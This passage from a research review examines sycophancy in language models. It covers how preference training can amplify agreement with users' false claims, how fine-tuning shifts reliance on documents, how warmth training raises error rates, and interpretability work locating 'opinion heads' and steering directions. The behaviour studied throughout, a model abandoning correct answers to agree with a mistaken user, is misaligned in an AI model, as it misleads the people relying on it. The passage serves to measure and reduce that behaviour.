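In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) examined whether people prefer replies that agree with the user. According to the summary by De Marez and colleagues, agreement with the user's stated views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred, and optimising replies against a preference model could increase several forms of sycophancy. The link between agreement and preference held after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. But this link doesn't show when a reward model will favour agreement over truth, or how much training with that reward model will change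 the language model.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the conditions mathematically. They treat preference training as a compromise between raising the reward and staying close to the starting model. The ideal solution reweights every reply that the starting model might give:

new probability ∝ starting probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β sets how hard the training pursues the reward. Now divide the possible replies to a user's false claim into those that agree and those that correct it. Let m₁ be the average of e^(β × reward) over the starting model's agreeing replies, and m₀ the same average over its correcting replies. Training increases agreement exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀, and the formula also gives the size of the change:

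log-odds of agreeing afterwards = log-odds before + log(m₁/m₀)

If every agreeing reply scores higher than every correcting reply by the same amount, the last term is β times that amount. The table shows the calculation for some invented cases.

| Agreement before training | Reward advantage of agreeing | β | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +1 | 1 | 40% |
| 20% | +1 | 2 | 65% |
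| 20% | −1 | 1 | 8% |
| 0.1% | +1 | 1 | 0.3% |

The reward favours agreement equally in the first and last rows, but in the last row the model still almost never agrees, because it gave the right answer a very high probability before preference training. Preference training in this idealised form can make a behaviour more common, but it cannot produce a reply that the starting model would never give.

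When β is small, training shifts the model toward whichever kind of reply has the higher average reward. Stronger optimisation (a larger β) gives more influence to replies with unusually high rewards. Suppose all corrections score 0, while 90% of agreeing replies score −1 and the other 10% score 3. Agreeing replies then average −0.6, and training at a β of 0.1 makes agreement slightly rarer. At a β of 1, the few high-scoring replies outweigh the rest, and the odds of agreement more than double.

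A reward model can favour correction even if people usually prefer agreement, because the outcome depends on the average log-odds that people prefer an agreeing reply to a correcting one. A few strong rejections of falsehood can therefore outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. For example, if people prefer agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten and only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average is slightly negative (−0.09), so the reward favours correction.

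People who rate replies might prefer agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake and believe the agreeing reply is true. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia conjecture, but did not test, that the second cause is strongest when the person who writes the prompt also rates the replies. Ratings based on shared mistakes would teach a model to repeat common misconceptions even if nobody rewarded flattery.

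### What reward models favour in practice

An experiment measured the bias in real reward models using factual questions in which the user either suggested a wrong answer or objected to the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a model wrote 64 replies under instructions to endorse the user's error and 64 under instructions to correct it. Publicly available reward models then scored the replies and gave the agreeing ones a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

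Researchers had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies grew, agreement became more common on prompts where agreeing earned a higher reward and less common on the others. The model also agreed with users more often after reinforcement learning than before it.

That last comparison is the most direct evidence here that preference training increases sycophancy, because it starts from a model that already works as an assistant. Sycophancy increased even though correction received a higher reward than agreement on most prompts. One possible reason is that training changes behaviour most on questions where the starting model sometimes agrees and sometimes corrects, and agreement may receive the higher reward more often on those questions.

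These results do not show that the effect is specific to users, because the study included no scores for replies to prompts in which a document made the false claim. A reward model might also give higher scores to replies that agree with a false passage, since raters given a passage about London may well expect the answer to come from it. Preference training would then increase compliance with both users and documents, as the context-weighting account predicts.

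### Reliance on documents rises, then falls

Supervised fine-tuning changes how models use documents, even though it doesn't reward approval. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B at intervals during fine-tuning on three common instruction datasets. The test prompts contradicted what the models had learned: altered biographies of 500 real people, passages about invented world events, and requests to end a famous saying with the wrong word, such as "heavy" after "Absence makes the heart grow".

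During training, all three models followed the prompt more often at first and then less often. In Llama 2, the average rate rose from about 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35%. On the invented events alone, it rose from 40% to almost 90% before declining. The peak came well before the model had seen all the training examples once, and scores on standard tests kept improving long afterward. Telling the models to prioritize the context did not prevent the decline.

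Goyal and colleagues explain this by a difference between training examples. If a passage says that Emmy loved playing the violin, a model needs the passage to identify her instrument. If it says the same of Einstein, the model may already have learned the answer. Examples like Emmy's produce the largest errors at first, so they dominate early training and teach the model to use the passage. Once it does so reliably, those errors shrink, and the model can improve further on examples like Einstein's by recalling the answer, which makes it rely more on recall and less on the passage.

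They tested this and two simpler explanations on Llama 2 by removing examples from Alpaca, one of the three training sets:

- Removing the 5% of examples that named countries or capitals did not stop the decline on questions about capitals, so the model had not simply memorised more capitals.
- Keeping only examples with a passage or other input, about 30% of the set, did not stop it either. The decline was therefore not just due to questions that had no context at all.
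- Removing the 25% of examples whose answers the model could best predict without the context almost eliminated it.

The last result supports the paper's explanation well. The paper also proves that a one-layer transformer goes through the same two phases under simplifying assumptions, though this proof is weaker evidence about full-sized models.

A later paper, *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025), found that models became worse at extracting information from the user's prompt after supervised fine-tuning. Instructions that depended on earlier context were rare in all three training sets examined, which fits the researchers' hypothesis that models learn to give less weight to what the user writes. Marking the context-dependent examples during training improved performance on such tasks. If models also gave less weight to the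 user's false beliefs, supervised fine-tuning would make them less sycophantic, but the tests mostly measured reading rather than disagreement with the user.

These results don't show that a tuned model follows documents less than its base model does, since Llama 2 followed them slightly more often at the end of tuning than at the start. Goyal and colleagues also measured how often the prompt prevailed, not how far it moved the model's preference. The later decline in document-following could therefore come from a growing truth margin, even if the passage shifted the model's preference as much as before. De Marez and colleagues found that tuned models did have a larger truth margin than base models.

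Goyal and colleagues gave the models no user opinions, so their results don't test the social-deference account. If user claims had kept gaining influence during training while passages lost it, that would have supported the account by showing that training affects the two differently.

### Users and documents before and after post-training

The 27-model comparison by Li and colleagues includes both base models and their post-trained versions. It reports a ratio of user to document influence, where a value above 1 means that the user counts for more. With post-training, the average ratio fell from 1.19 to 0.85 in the Llama family, a shift from favouring users to favouring documents, and from 0.95 to 0.84 in Qwen3.

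If post-training mainly taught deference to users, this ratio should have risen. Li and colleagues suggest that post-training may instead teach models to favour authoritative sources. Within Qwen3, the document's advantage was larger when the model reasoned before answering (a ratio of 0.80) than when it answered directly (0.89).

The ratio does not show what happened to each source separately. Li and colleagues give separate odds ratios for some of their models, and the table converts these into changes in log-odds from the base model to the post-trained one.

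| Model | Questions | Change for the user | Change for the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Commonsense | +0.22 | +0.37 |
| Llama 3 8B | Mathematics | −1.60 | −0.99 |
| Llama 3 70B | Commonsense | −0.61 | −0.27 |
| Llama 3 70B | Mathematics | −2.35 | −2.19 |
| Qwen3 8B | Commonsense | +0.45 | +0.48 |
| Qwen3 8B | Mathematics | +0.51 | +0.26 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning | Commonsense | +0.12 | +0.76 |
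| Qwen3 8B, reasoning | Mathematics | −1.04 | −1.30 |

In every row, the two sources gained or lost influence together, and in all but one, their average change was larger than the difference between them. The context-weighting account predicts this pattern, although a change in how sure the models were of their answers could also have moved both figures. The document gained influence relative to the user in six of the eight rows, all except the two for Qwen3 8B on mathematics, so training can also change the two sources' influence separately.

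Because these figures come from correct statements, a fall may mean that the model has become worse at accepting help. However, the study by De Marez and colleagues also found a fall with false statements. On identical questions, instruction-tuned models abandoned 16.3% of their correct answers, compared with 23.3% for base models. The reduction was larger for users' beliefs than for claims by experts and other people, as the comparison across sizes showed. Tuning increased the push from users' beliefs by 1.75 in log-odds and the push from the other speakers by 3.98, so users again lost influence relative to outside sources.

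That difference is uncertain, because neither change in push was clearly different from zero after correction for the wider spread of the tuned models' preferences. The overall drop in flips also may not hold for models in general, because tuning made some small models worse. Only the drop for users' beliefs remained reliable when De Marez and colleagues accounted for the choice of models. They cite *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* as finding no clear effect of post-training in three open model families, which also suggests that post-training doesn't reliably make sycophancy worse.

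These results need not contradict the increase that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia found. They compared an assistant before and after reinforcement learning, whereas De Marez and colleagues compared base models with the final trained models. Supervised fine-tuning could greatly increase models' confidence in correct answers, and preference training could then undo part of that gain. The tests also differ, since choosing between two lettered options leaves little room for the diplomatic half-agreement that people may reward in free text.

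### Training for warmth

A model can also become more agreeable without any training on preferences. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), the researchers told GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's replies in 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style without changing their meaning or facts. They trained five models, including Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies, then tested the models on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

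When the user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the original models'. It was already about 7 points higher when the prompt contained neither a belief nor an emotion, and so offered no opinion to agree with. Most of the extra errors can therefore be explained without deference.

The wider gap under a false belief doesn't prove a stronger push either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that warmth training lowers a model's truth margin from 3 to 2, while the push from a user's claim stays at 2.

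| Prompt | Chance of the false answer, original | Chance of the false answer, warm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 5% | 12% | 7 points |
| With the user's false belief | 27% | 50% | 23 points |

The gap between the two models grows when the user states a belief, even though the belief shifts both models equally. Ibrahim and colleagues measured errors rather than log-odds, so their results cannot show how much of the increase came from each source.

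Prompts that express a feeling give better evidence of a social effect. When the user expressed sadness but stated no belief, the gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points. Sadness has no bearing on the answer to a trivia question, so the wider gap cannot be explained by models treating the prompt as evidence about the answer. The gap narrowed to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration or deference towards the model, while anger and happiness made no significant difference.

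### Do the controls exclude general damage?

Further training can simply make a model worse, and Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks for this:

- On MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, four of the five warm models scored about as well as before. Llama 3.1 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU.
- Warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.
- Warm replies were shorter (734 characters on average, against 877), but after adjustment for length the increase in errors on plain questions was still 7.0 points.
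- Three of the models, when trained on the same conversations in a cold, concise style, ranged from 3 points more errors than the originals to 13 points fewer.
- Instructing those three models to be warm, without training them, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

The cold training is the most informative check. It used the same conversations and the same kind of training, so fine-tuning alone cannot explain the errors in those three models. It did not cover Llama 3.1 8B or Mistral Small, and damage to the model is still a likely part of the explanation for Llama, which also lost general knowledge. The cold replies were also direct and brief, so they differed from the warm ones in more than warmth.

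Good scores on standard multiple-choice and mathematics tests show that a model has kept much of its ability, but not that it still states facts as accurately in conversation. The warm models' error rate on ordinary trivia questions was 4.9 points higher even when the user expressed no belief about the answer. Warmth training may also make models less safe. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) reports that it makes them easier to manipulate into producing harmful output.

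The controls therefore rule out broad incapacity in most of the models, but not a narrower decline in factual accuracy that the user's belief then makes worse. Separating this decline from deference would require testing the warm and original models on the same questions after a false passage. If warmth increased errors as much after the passage as after the user's claim, the cause would be weaker factual knowledge or a greater weight on the prompt. If it increased errors more after the user's claim, that would suggest social deference.

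### A new tendency or an old one?

Some of the tendency to agree with users appears before preference training. Perez and colleagues found that base models matched users' views about as often as preference-trained ones. Three older models without instruction tuning also agreed more with views introduced by "I believe" than by "they believe". OpenAI's base models hardly followed users' opinions, so the starting tendency varies between model families.

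The warmth experiment also suggests that training draws on associations already in the model. The rewritten replies were supposed to keep the facts of the originals, and no reward favoured agreement. Yet training on fewer than 4,000 friendlier replies made the models less accurate and more agreeable. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that, in human writing, warmth often goes with avoiding unwelcome truths. A model that learned this association in pretraining could start avoiding such truths when it is trained to sound warm. However, the models had already been through post-training before the experiment, so the association could also come from human preferences.

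The evidence that training reuses what a model already has is more direct for documents. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) trained models to follow the prompt where it contradicted their memory. Direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model, raised the scores of five models by 0.36 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. Before this training, the starting model already had a pattern of internal activity linked to following the context. Suppressing this pattern after training reduced the gain, and strengthening it in the starting model reproduced 35% of the gain.

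This also shows that preference training does not inherently teach models to please users. The behavior it strengthens depends on what the preferred replies have in common. Training on pairs that reward following a document makes models follow documents, while training on pairs that reward agreement can make them agree.

The evidence suggests that post-training reshapes models' existing deference to users and is not its main source. Preference training can strengthen agreement where a model already wavers and the reward favours agreement. Over post-training as a whole, however, the open models tested here mostly became more certain of the truth and gave users less weight relative to documents. Post-training may still teach a smaller bias towards users, particularly in free conversation, where people's taste for agreement has more influence on which replies they prefer.

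To test for that bias, researchers would have to present the same false claim, once from the user and once from a document, to a single model at every stage of its training. OLMo 2 makes this possible on a small scale. De Marez and colleagues included its intermediate versions but did not analyse the stages separately. Outside researchers cannot run the test on models such as Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 unless the developers give them access to versions from earlier in training.

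## Studies that locate context use and sycophancy inside models

Researchers can read and change the internal activity that produces an open model's answers. If one process weighs all context against learned knowledge, a false passage and a user's mistaken claim should affect the answer through many of the same parts of the model. If models defer to users for a separate reason, some parts should affect how the model responds to users' claims but not to other text.

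A transformer processes a prompt through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3.1 8B). At each word position it keeps a list of several thousand numbers, called the residual stream. In every layer, attention heads and a block called the MLP (multilayer perceptron) add information to this stream. The MLP transforms the numbers at each position separately. The model predicts the next word from the stream at the last position, so most studies examine at which layer the false claim and the learned answer reach that position, and which heads add them.

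### Memory heads and context heads

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) traced this process in two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They told the model that the capital of France was Rome, then asked it for the capital. They used only questions that the model could answer correctly from memory.

These studies mainly used ablation, which sets the output of one part of the model to zero. If the probability of an answer then falls, the answer depended on that part. But ablation removes everything the part does, so a fall doesn't show how the part contributed. If the probability doesn't fall, the part may still have contributed, because other parts may have taken over.

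In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the process had three stages:

1. In the early layers, MLP blocks add information about the words in the prompt.
2. Attention then carries the question to the last position, first the relation ("capital of") and then the subject ("France").
3. From about layer 24, attention heads bring in the candidate answers. Memory heads recall "Paris", and context heads copy "Rome" from the false statement.

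The false statement also helped the model recall the correct answer. When GPT-2 XL was about to answer "Paris", blocking its attention to "Rome" in the statement made "Paris" more likely, but blocking its attention to "France" made "Paris" less likely.

Jin and colleagues then removed one group of heads at a time in eight models with up to 13 billion parameters. Removing context heads raised the average share of memory-based answers from 49.7% to 93.7%. Removing memory heads raised the share of prompt-based answers from 50.3% to 88.8%.

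When the prompt contained both a true and a false statement about the capital, GPT-2 XL gave the true answer 97.6% of the time, but it copied that answer from the prompt instead of recalling it. Its learned knowledge apparently influenced which statement it copied, which doesn't fit a simple contest between the two groups.

### Heads that change roles

The one-line statement in these experiments is a weak kind of false context. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) repeated the ablations in Gemma 2B with coherent false passages. The table shows the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the false capital when the context was a one-line statement, and the effect of removing the same heads when it was a passage.

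| Head removed | Change in the false answer's probability, one-line statement | Change, coherent passage |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

The last two heads favoured the learned answer in one case and the false answer in the other. Li and colleagues attribute this to the input a head receives from earlier layers, which differs between a sentence and a passage. They call the result a superposition of contextual information and parametric memory, meaning the same head can contribute to both.

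Interventions also interfered with each other. After a coherent false passage, the target answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the one head whose removal helped most raised this to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14.

Li and colleagues found some heads that had the same effect across different kinds of prompt. They could reverse most of the model's preference for the false passage by scaling only these heads' outputs up or down. The division into memory and context heads is therefore partly right, but a map based on one-line statements may not hold for passages or for what users say. A head that matters for sycophancy but is missing from such a map may still help the model use other kinds of context.

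### A single adjustable direction

Even if many heads supply the two answers, a simple mechanism could choose between them. Minder, Du and colleagues looked for a part of the model that makes this choice in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024). Their prompts contained a false statement as context, a question, and an instruction either to ignore the context or to answer only from it. After fine-tuning on this task, versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2 followed the instructions with 85–95% accuracy.

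They used activation patching, which runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect and copies the activity of one part from the first run into the second. If the second run now gives the first run's answer, that part carries information about the difference. Patching is more specific than ablation because it leaves in place whatever the two runs share. Three pairs of prompts separated the three steps that the task seems to require:

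- To find where the model registers the instruction, they changed only the instruction.
- To find where it recalls the learned answer, they changed the country in the question and told the model to ignore the context.
- To find where it reads the false answer, they changed the city in the false statement and told the model to rely on it.

In each model, they then found a single direction in one layer that controlled the choice. A direction here is a weighted sum that reduces the thousands of numbers in the residual stream to one. Setting that number to one value made the model answer from the context, and another value made it answer from memory.

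The direction came from a fine-tuned model, but it also worked in the corresponding base model and in the ordinary instruction-tuned version, even when the prompt did not specify which source to use. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have used something the models already had. Models that were better at the task separated the two kinds of answer more clearly along this direction.

This is the closest thing to the general weighting process that the context-weighting account proposes. However, a direction that controls the answer when researchers set it by hand may not normally determine the answer. The task also offered a choice between two simple answers, with no speaker and no variation in the strength of the evidence. A model could have one switch for using or ignoring the context and still estimate each source's reliability elsewhere in the network.

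### Is context use one mechanism?

Kukreja and colleagues found that an irrelevant sentence about computers weakened "Berlin" as a model's answer for the capital of Germany, and they searched for the attention heads involved. A head scored high if it attended to the irrelevant sentence and made a smaller direct contribution to the right answer than it did without that sentence. They call the top-scoring heads intrusion heads.

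These heads added content related to the distracting words, but they supported "Berlin" less mainly because the question itself contributed less.

Kukreja and colleagues compared the top 20 intrusion heads in Llama 3.1 8B with 36 heads that Niu and colleagues had linked to contextual entrainment, and found no overlap. Two random sets of these sizes would share 0.7 heads on average and none about half the time, so the lack of overlap shows only that the sets are not closely related. The heads' positions are better evidence that the sets differ, since 17 of the 20 intrusion heads were in the last third of the layers, compared with 3 of the 36 entrainment heads.

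The overlap with retrieval heads, which bring in the answer when the prompt states it correctly, was larger. Between 3 and 6 of the top 20 heads appeared in both rankings, depending on the model, while chance would produce less than one. To see whether the remaining heads had different functions, the researchers stopped each group from attending to the context and measured the score of the right answer.

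| Model | Heads blocked | Change with a helpful sentence | Change with an irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Intrusion only | −0.06 | +0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Retrieval only | −0.49 | +0.03 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Intrusion only | −0.11 | +0.16 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Retrieval only | −0.07 | +0.07 |

In Llama, the retrieval heads were far more important than the intrusion heads for using helpful context. In Pythia, the two roles were less distinct, and blocking the intrusion heads removed slightly more of the benefit of helpful context than blocking the retrieval heads did.

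At the level of heads, context use involves more than one mechanism. This doesn't refute the context-weighting account, which already treats mention and evidence as separate contributors to the push. Several groups of heads could also feed a common choice like the one that Minder and colleagues describe. But researchers who compare sycophancy with "the context mechanism" need to specify whether they mean copying a word, using a statement as evidence or being distracted. Kukreja and colleagues used irrelevant text to find their intrusion heads, so their comparisons don't show which heads act when the context contradicts what the model knows.

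### When a user's opinion changes the answer

Studies of sycophancy began with the question of when the user's opinion takes effect. Wang and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as if that layer were the last. At each layer, they compared the scores of the four options in an exam question with and without a mistaken opinion from the user.

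In the first ten layers of Llama 3.1 8B, neither the correct answer nor the user's answer had a clear lead. At around layers 16–19, the correct answer pulled ahead if the prompt contained no user opinion, but the user's answer pulled ahead if it did. The overall difference in output probabilities between the two kinds of prompt peaked later, near layer 23. Patching activity at the point where the two diverged could reduce sycophancy, so the change there helped cause the final answer.

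Wang and colleagues describe this as the opinion overriding learned knowledge. In their layer-by-layer results, however, the model never developed a strong preference for the correct answer when the user stated an opinion, so there seems to have been no strong preference in the output scores to override. The knowledge may still have been present in a form that the logit lens cannot read.

They also examined why a user's claimed expertise made so little difference. The models' internal activity largely overlapped for users who claimed to be beginners, intermediates or experts, and they concluded that the models do not encode expertise. This seems too strong, because describing a third person as an expert did raise agreement on average in the same study. The models could therefore use such descriptions at least some of the time. First-person opinions changed activity in the last layers more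 than third-person ones did, which matches their greater effect on the answers but doesn't explain it.

### Opinion heads

The logit lens shows when an answer is ready for output, but information that leads to the answer may arrive earlier. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues compared three versions of each multiple-choice question. For one question, the model correctly chose D, helium, in the plain version. In the second version, the user said they believed the answer was B, hydrogen, and the model switched to B. The third version contained no opinion but swapped the letters of helium and hydrogen, and the model again answered B, which was now correct.

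They patched activity at the last position from the plain run into each altered run, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the original preference came back:

recovery = (patched preference − altered preference) / (plain preference − altered preference)

Each preference is the score of D minus the score of B. As an invented example, if the preference is 4 in the plain run, −2 after the opinion and 1 after patching, then patching recovers 3 of the 6 points lost, or 50%.

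In Llama 3.1 8B, patching had almost no effect on the swapped-letter version until layer 17, so the model selects a letter at that layer or later. In the version with the opinion, recovery began to rise around layer 12. The user's opinion had reached the last position about five layers before the model retrieved an answer.

Patching single heads revealed two groups. Heads in the later layers affected both altered versions, and their effects in the two were closely correlated (0.85). These heads seem to retrieve whatever answer the model is going to give. A few heads in earlier layers, which Chen and colleagues call opinion heads, mattered mainly when there was an opinion. Patching the top four together reduced the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. The starting rate was 100% because the test used only questions on which the opinion had changed a correct answer.

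When the researchers ablated a single opinion head, accuracy rose by up to 44 percentage points under pressure and fell by at most 6 points on plain questions. The signal was spread over more heads in Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

Chen and colleagues trained linear probes on the output of the opinion heads to find out what information it carries. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a fact, such as which option the user named, from the activity of one part of a model. If the probe predicts accurately, that part contains the information, although the model may not use it. The opinion heads strongly encoded the user's answer but not the correct one, while the retrieval heads encoded the answer the model gave.

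The opinion heads appear to carry a pointer to the user's answer more than the answer itself. When the researchers transplanted a retrieval head's output into an unrelated trivia question, the answer to the original question became much more likely. Transplanting an opinion head's output had only about a fifth of that effect, as we would expect if the pointer has little to refer to in the new prompt.

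Simple copying doesn't explain these heads either. None of the top ten met the standard criteria for an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what came after it. Eight of the ten stayed in the top ten when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words. So the opinion heads respond to more than mention of the wrong answer, which is only one of the four contributors to the push. But every opinion in these tests came from the user, so the tests do not show whether the heads respond specifically to users or to any claim about the answer.

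### Doubt without a rival answer

A user who only asks "Are you sure?" doesn't suggest another answer for the model to adopt. Only 4 of the top 10 early heads for this kind of challenge were also among the top heads for user opinions. Several of the others encoded the model's original, correct answer, and Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress it. At the level of heads, sycophancy therefore involves more than one mechanism, as does context use.

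*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) studied the same kind of challenge in Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B. Its probes distinguished conversations in which the model gave way from those in which it held firm. In Gemma, a probe on the residual stream at layer 15 was 99.6% accurate, and one on an MLP block near layer 10 reached 97.3%. However, a probe could do well just by detecting an apology, because the labelled examples included the model's second reply and a model that gives way often apologises.

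They therefore tested whether the directions found by the probes could change behaviour. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to a model's activity while it answers:

new activity = old activity + strength × direction

If behaviour changes, the direction can influence it. But a large enough change in almost any direction can disrupt a model, so a convincing test also needs to try random directions for comparison. The table gives the accuracy of the second answer, after the user's challenge.

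| Intervention | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6% | 37.2% |
| Random direction in attention heads | 42.7% | 39.0% |
| Probe direction in MLP blocks | 39.6% | 39.8% |
| Probe direction in attention heads | 53.6% | 49.3% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 48.1% | 48.2% |

The MLP blocks contained the information, but steering them gave little control. Steering a small set of attention heads in the middle layers worked in both models. It also worked better than instructing the model to stay truthful, though only by about a point in Llama. The influential heads attended more than other heads to the words in which the user expressed doubt.

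Genadi and colleagues found limited overlap between their direction and directions that earlier work had linked to truthfulness. They conclude that factual accuracy and resistance to a challenge depend on related but distinct mechanisms.

### Heads that help a model resist

Removing opinion heads makes a model less sycophantic, whereas Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, found heads whose removal makes a model more sycophantic. The study ranked heads by how much their output differed between users' right and wrong beliefs, and again by how much it differed between true and false statements with no user involved. In Gemma 2 2B, 13 of the top 15 heads appeared in both rankings. Across twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the median overlap was 67%.

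Silencing the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy in judging statements changed only from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the model detects the user's error but agrees anyway, and that these heads control deference rather than knowledge.

The first result is striking, but its interpretation goes further than the evidence. Both prompts used for the sycophancy ranking contain a user's opinion, so the comparison can't detect heads that respond equally to right and wrong opinions. Chen and colleagues argue that the remaining heads probably reflect truthfulness rather than the opinion. That would explain why they overlap so much with heads that respond to false statements, and why removing them makes matters worse.

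Stable accuracy also doesn't prove that the model's knowledge was unaffected. If silencing the heads cut many truth margins from 4 to 1, no plain answer would change, but a user's claim with a push of 2 would now change the model's answer when it wouldn't have before. Another model in the study, Qwen3 8B, kept an accuracy of 50% when its shared heads were silenced, but if half the statements were true, it was guessing both before and after.

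Silencing these heads in Gemma did not make the model worse at judging statements, which is also puzzling if the heads supply the signal that a statement is false. Either other parts of the model supply the same signal, or the model can judge statements without these heads' signal.

In the 70-billion-parameter models, neutralising the shared heads no longer had a clear effect. Pandey attributes this to redundancy and relies instead on a broader intervention for these models, removing the sycophancy direction from the whole residual stream. Removing this direction in Llama 3.3 70B raised agreement with mistaken users by 27 percentage points.

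The same intervention raised agreement by only 10.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B, which has the same base weights but earlier post-training. The newer version was much less sycophantic before the intervention (3.5% versus 39%), yet the two had a similar proportion of shared heads. The newer post-training apparently changed how the model used these heads more than which heads were shared. The effect may be larger in the newer version partly because it started with more correct answers that the intervention could change.

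Many of the same heads were active during opinion tailoring, but the direction of their output was nearly unrelated to the one for factual correctness. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Here it was below 0.14, compared with 0.43–0.81 between sycophancy and factual falsehood. Two behaviours can therefore use the same heads in different ways, so overlap alone does not prove a common mechanism.

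### Attention heads or MLP blocks?

Most of this work points to attention heads. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) ranked heads by their effect on sycophantic output and found that treating a whole MLP block as one unit was ineffective. Two later studies looked at smaller parts of MLP blocks and did locate sycophancy there.

*A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) trained probes on sparse features of Gemma 2's activity and traced the most predictive features to about 3% of MLP neurons. The 3% figure partly depends on the choice of cutoff, since the selected neurons accounted for 20% of the total signal.

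*Belief Without Justification* (Noël, 2026) traces sycophancy to a smaller part of the model than the other studies do. In ten of eleven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, that part is the dominant directions of a single MLP weight matrix, along which the matrix amplifies its input most. Weakening these directions lowered sycophancy by 31 to 77 percentage points, and strengthening them raised it by 18 points on otherwise neutral prompts. The exception was Mistral 7B v0.3, as the structure of its weights had predicted. Chen and colleagues also found the opinion signal more widely spread in that model than in Llama.

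These findings can all be true, because a signal that passes from attention heads through an MLP block to the output can be interrupted at several points. A researcher who tested only one of those points would see it as the location of sycophancy. The dominant directions of a matrix also affect much of what passes through it, so weakening them would be specific to sycophancy only if the model still used documents and accepted good corrections as well as it did before.

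### Comparing the two sets of findings

Studies have best mapped what happens inside models when the prompt contains a one-line false statement with no speaker, and when a user states an opinion. The table shows the same three steps for both cases.

| Step | False statement (GPT-2 XL, 48 layers) | User's opinion (Llama 3.1 8B, 32 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| The claim reaches the last position | In the middle to late layers, as a copy of the false answer | From about layer 12, as a pointer to the user's answer |
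| The model retrieves an answer | Mostly from layer 24, with memory heads and context heads supplying different answers | From layer 17, with one group of heads supplying whichever answer wins |
| One answer wins | As the outputs of the two groups combine | As the pointer redirects retrieval, with a clear preference by about layer 19 |

Retrieval takes place in the second half of the layers in both cases. The larger difference is in how the claim overrides the learned answer. In GPT-2 XL, the model retrieves the learned answer, and the false answer competes with it. In Llama, the opinion takes effect before retrieval and changes what the model retrieves, which fits the finding by Wang and colleagues that the correct answer never builds up a lead.

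The difference could come from the format of the questions rather than from a special route by which users influence the model. A multiple-choice prompt already contains the right answer, and at layer 17 the model selects an option. It may have used its learned knowledge earlier, at the positions where the options appear. In the capitals test, the model has to recall "Paris" from memory. The pointer can't depend only on option letters, because eight of the top ten opinion heads were the same on trivia questions without options. The two models also differ in age, size and training, which could explain some of the difference.

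A comparison Chen and colleagues made for another purpose suggests that the early step doesn't depend on a user. They gave the base version of Llama 3.1 8B the assertion "The answer is (B)", which names no speaker. The base model already had early heads that carried this claim and later heads that retrieved an answer. Seven of its top ten early heads and nine of its top ten retrieval heads were also in the instruction-tuned model's top ten for the same assertion.

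Post-training barely changed the retrieval heads but more than doubled the average effect of the ten strongest early heads, from 0.051 to 0.116 on the recovery scale. The model could have learned to give more weight to any claim in the prompt, as the context-weighting account holds, or to what users say in particular. Both explanations are possible because the instruction-tuned model received the assertion inside a user's message, while the base model received it as plain text.

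The studies' methods also affect which components they identify. Jin and colleagues compared answers from memory with answers from context, Chen and colleagues compared prompts with and without an opinion, and Pandey compared right opinions with wrong ones. Each comparison picks out different heads, even in the same model. Rankings by patching, ablation and probe accuracy can disagree too, as they did for the MLP blocks in Gemma 3. Heads can also change roles between a sentence and a passage, so a difference between the heads used for users' statements and those used for documents may not be caused by who is speaking.

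The findings of Minder et al. and Chen et al. are the easiest to combine, because both groups studied Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Gemma 2 9B. In any of these models, a researcher could use the direction that Minder et al. found to make the model answer from memory, then measure whether it still gives in to a mistaken user.

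## Tests of whether sycophancy and context use share internal parts

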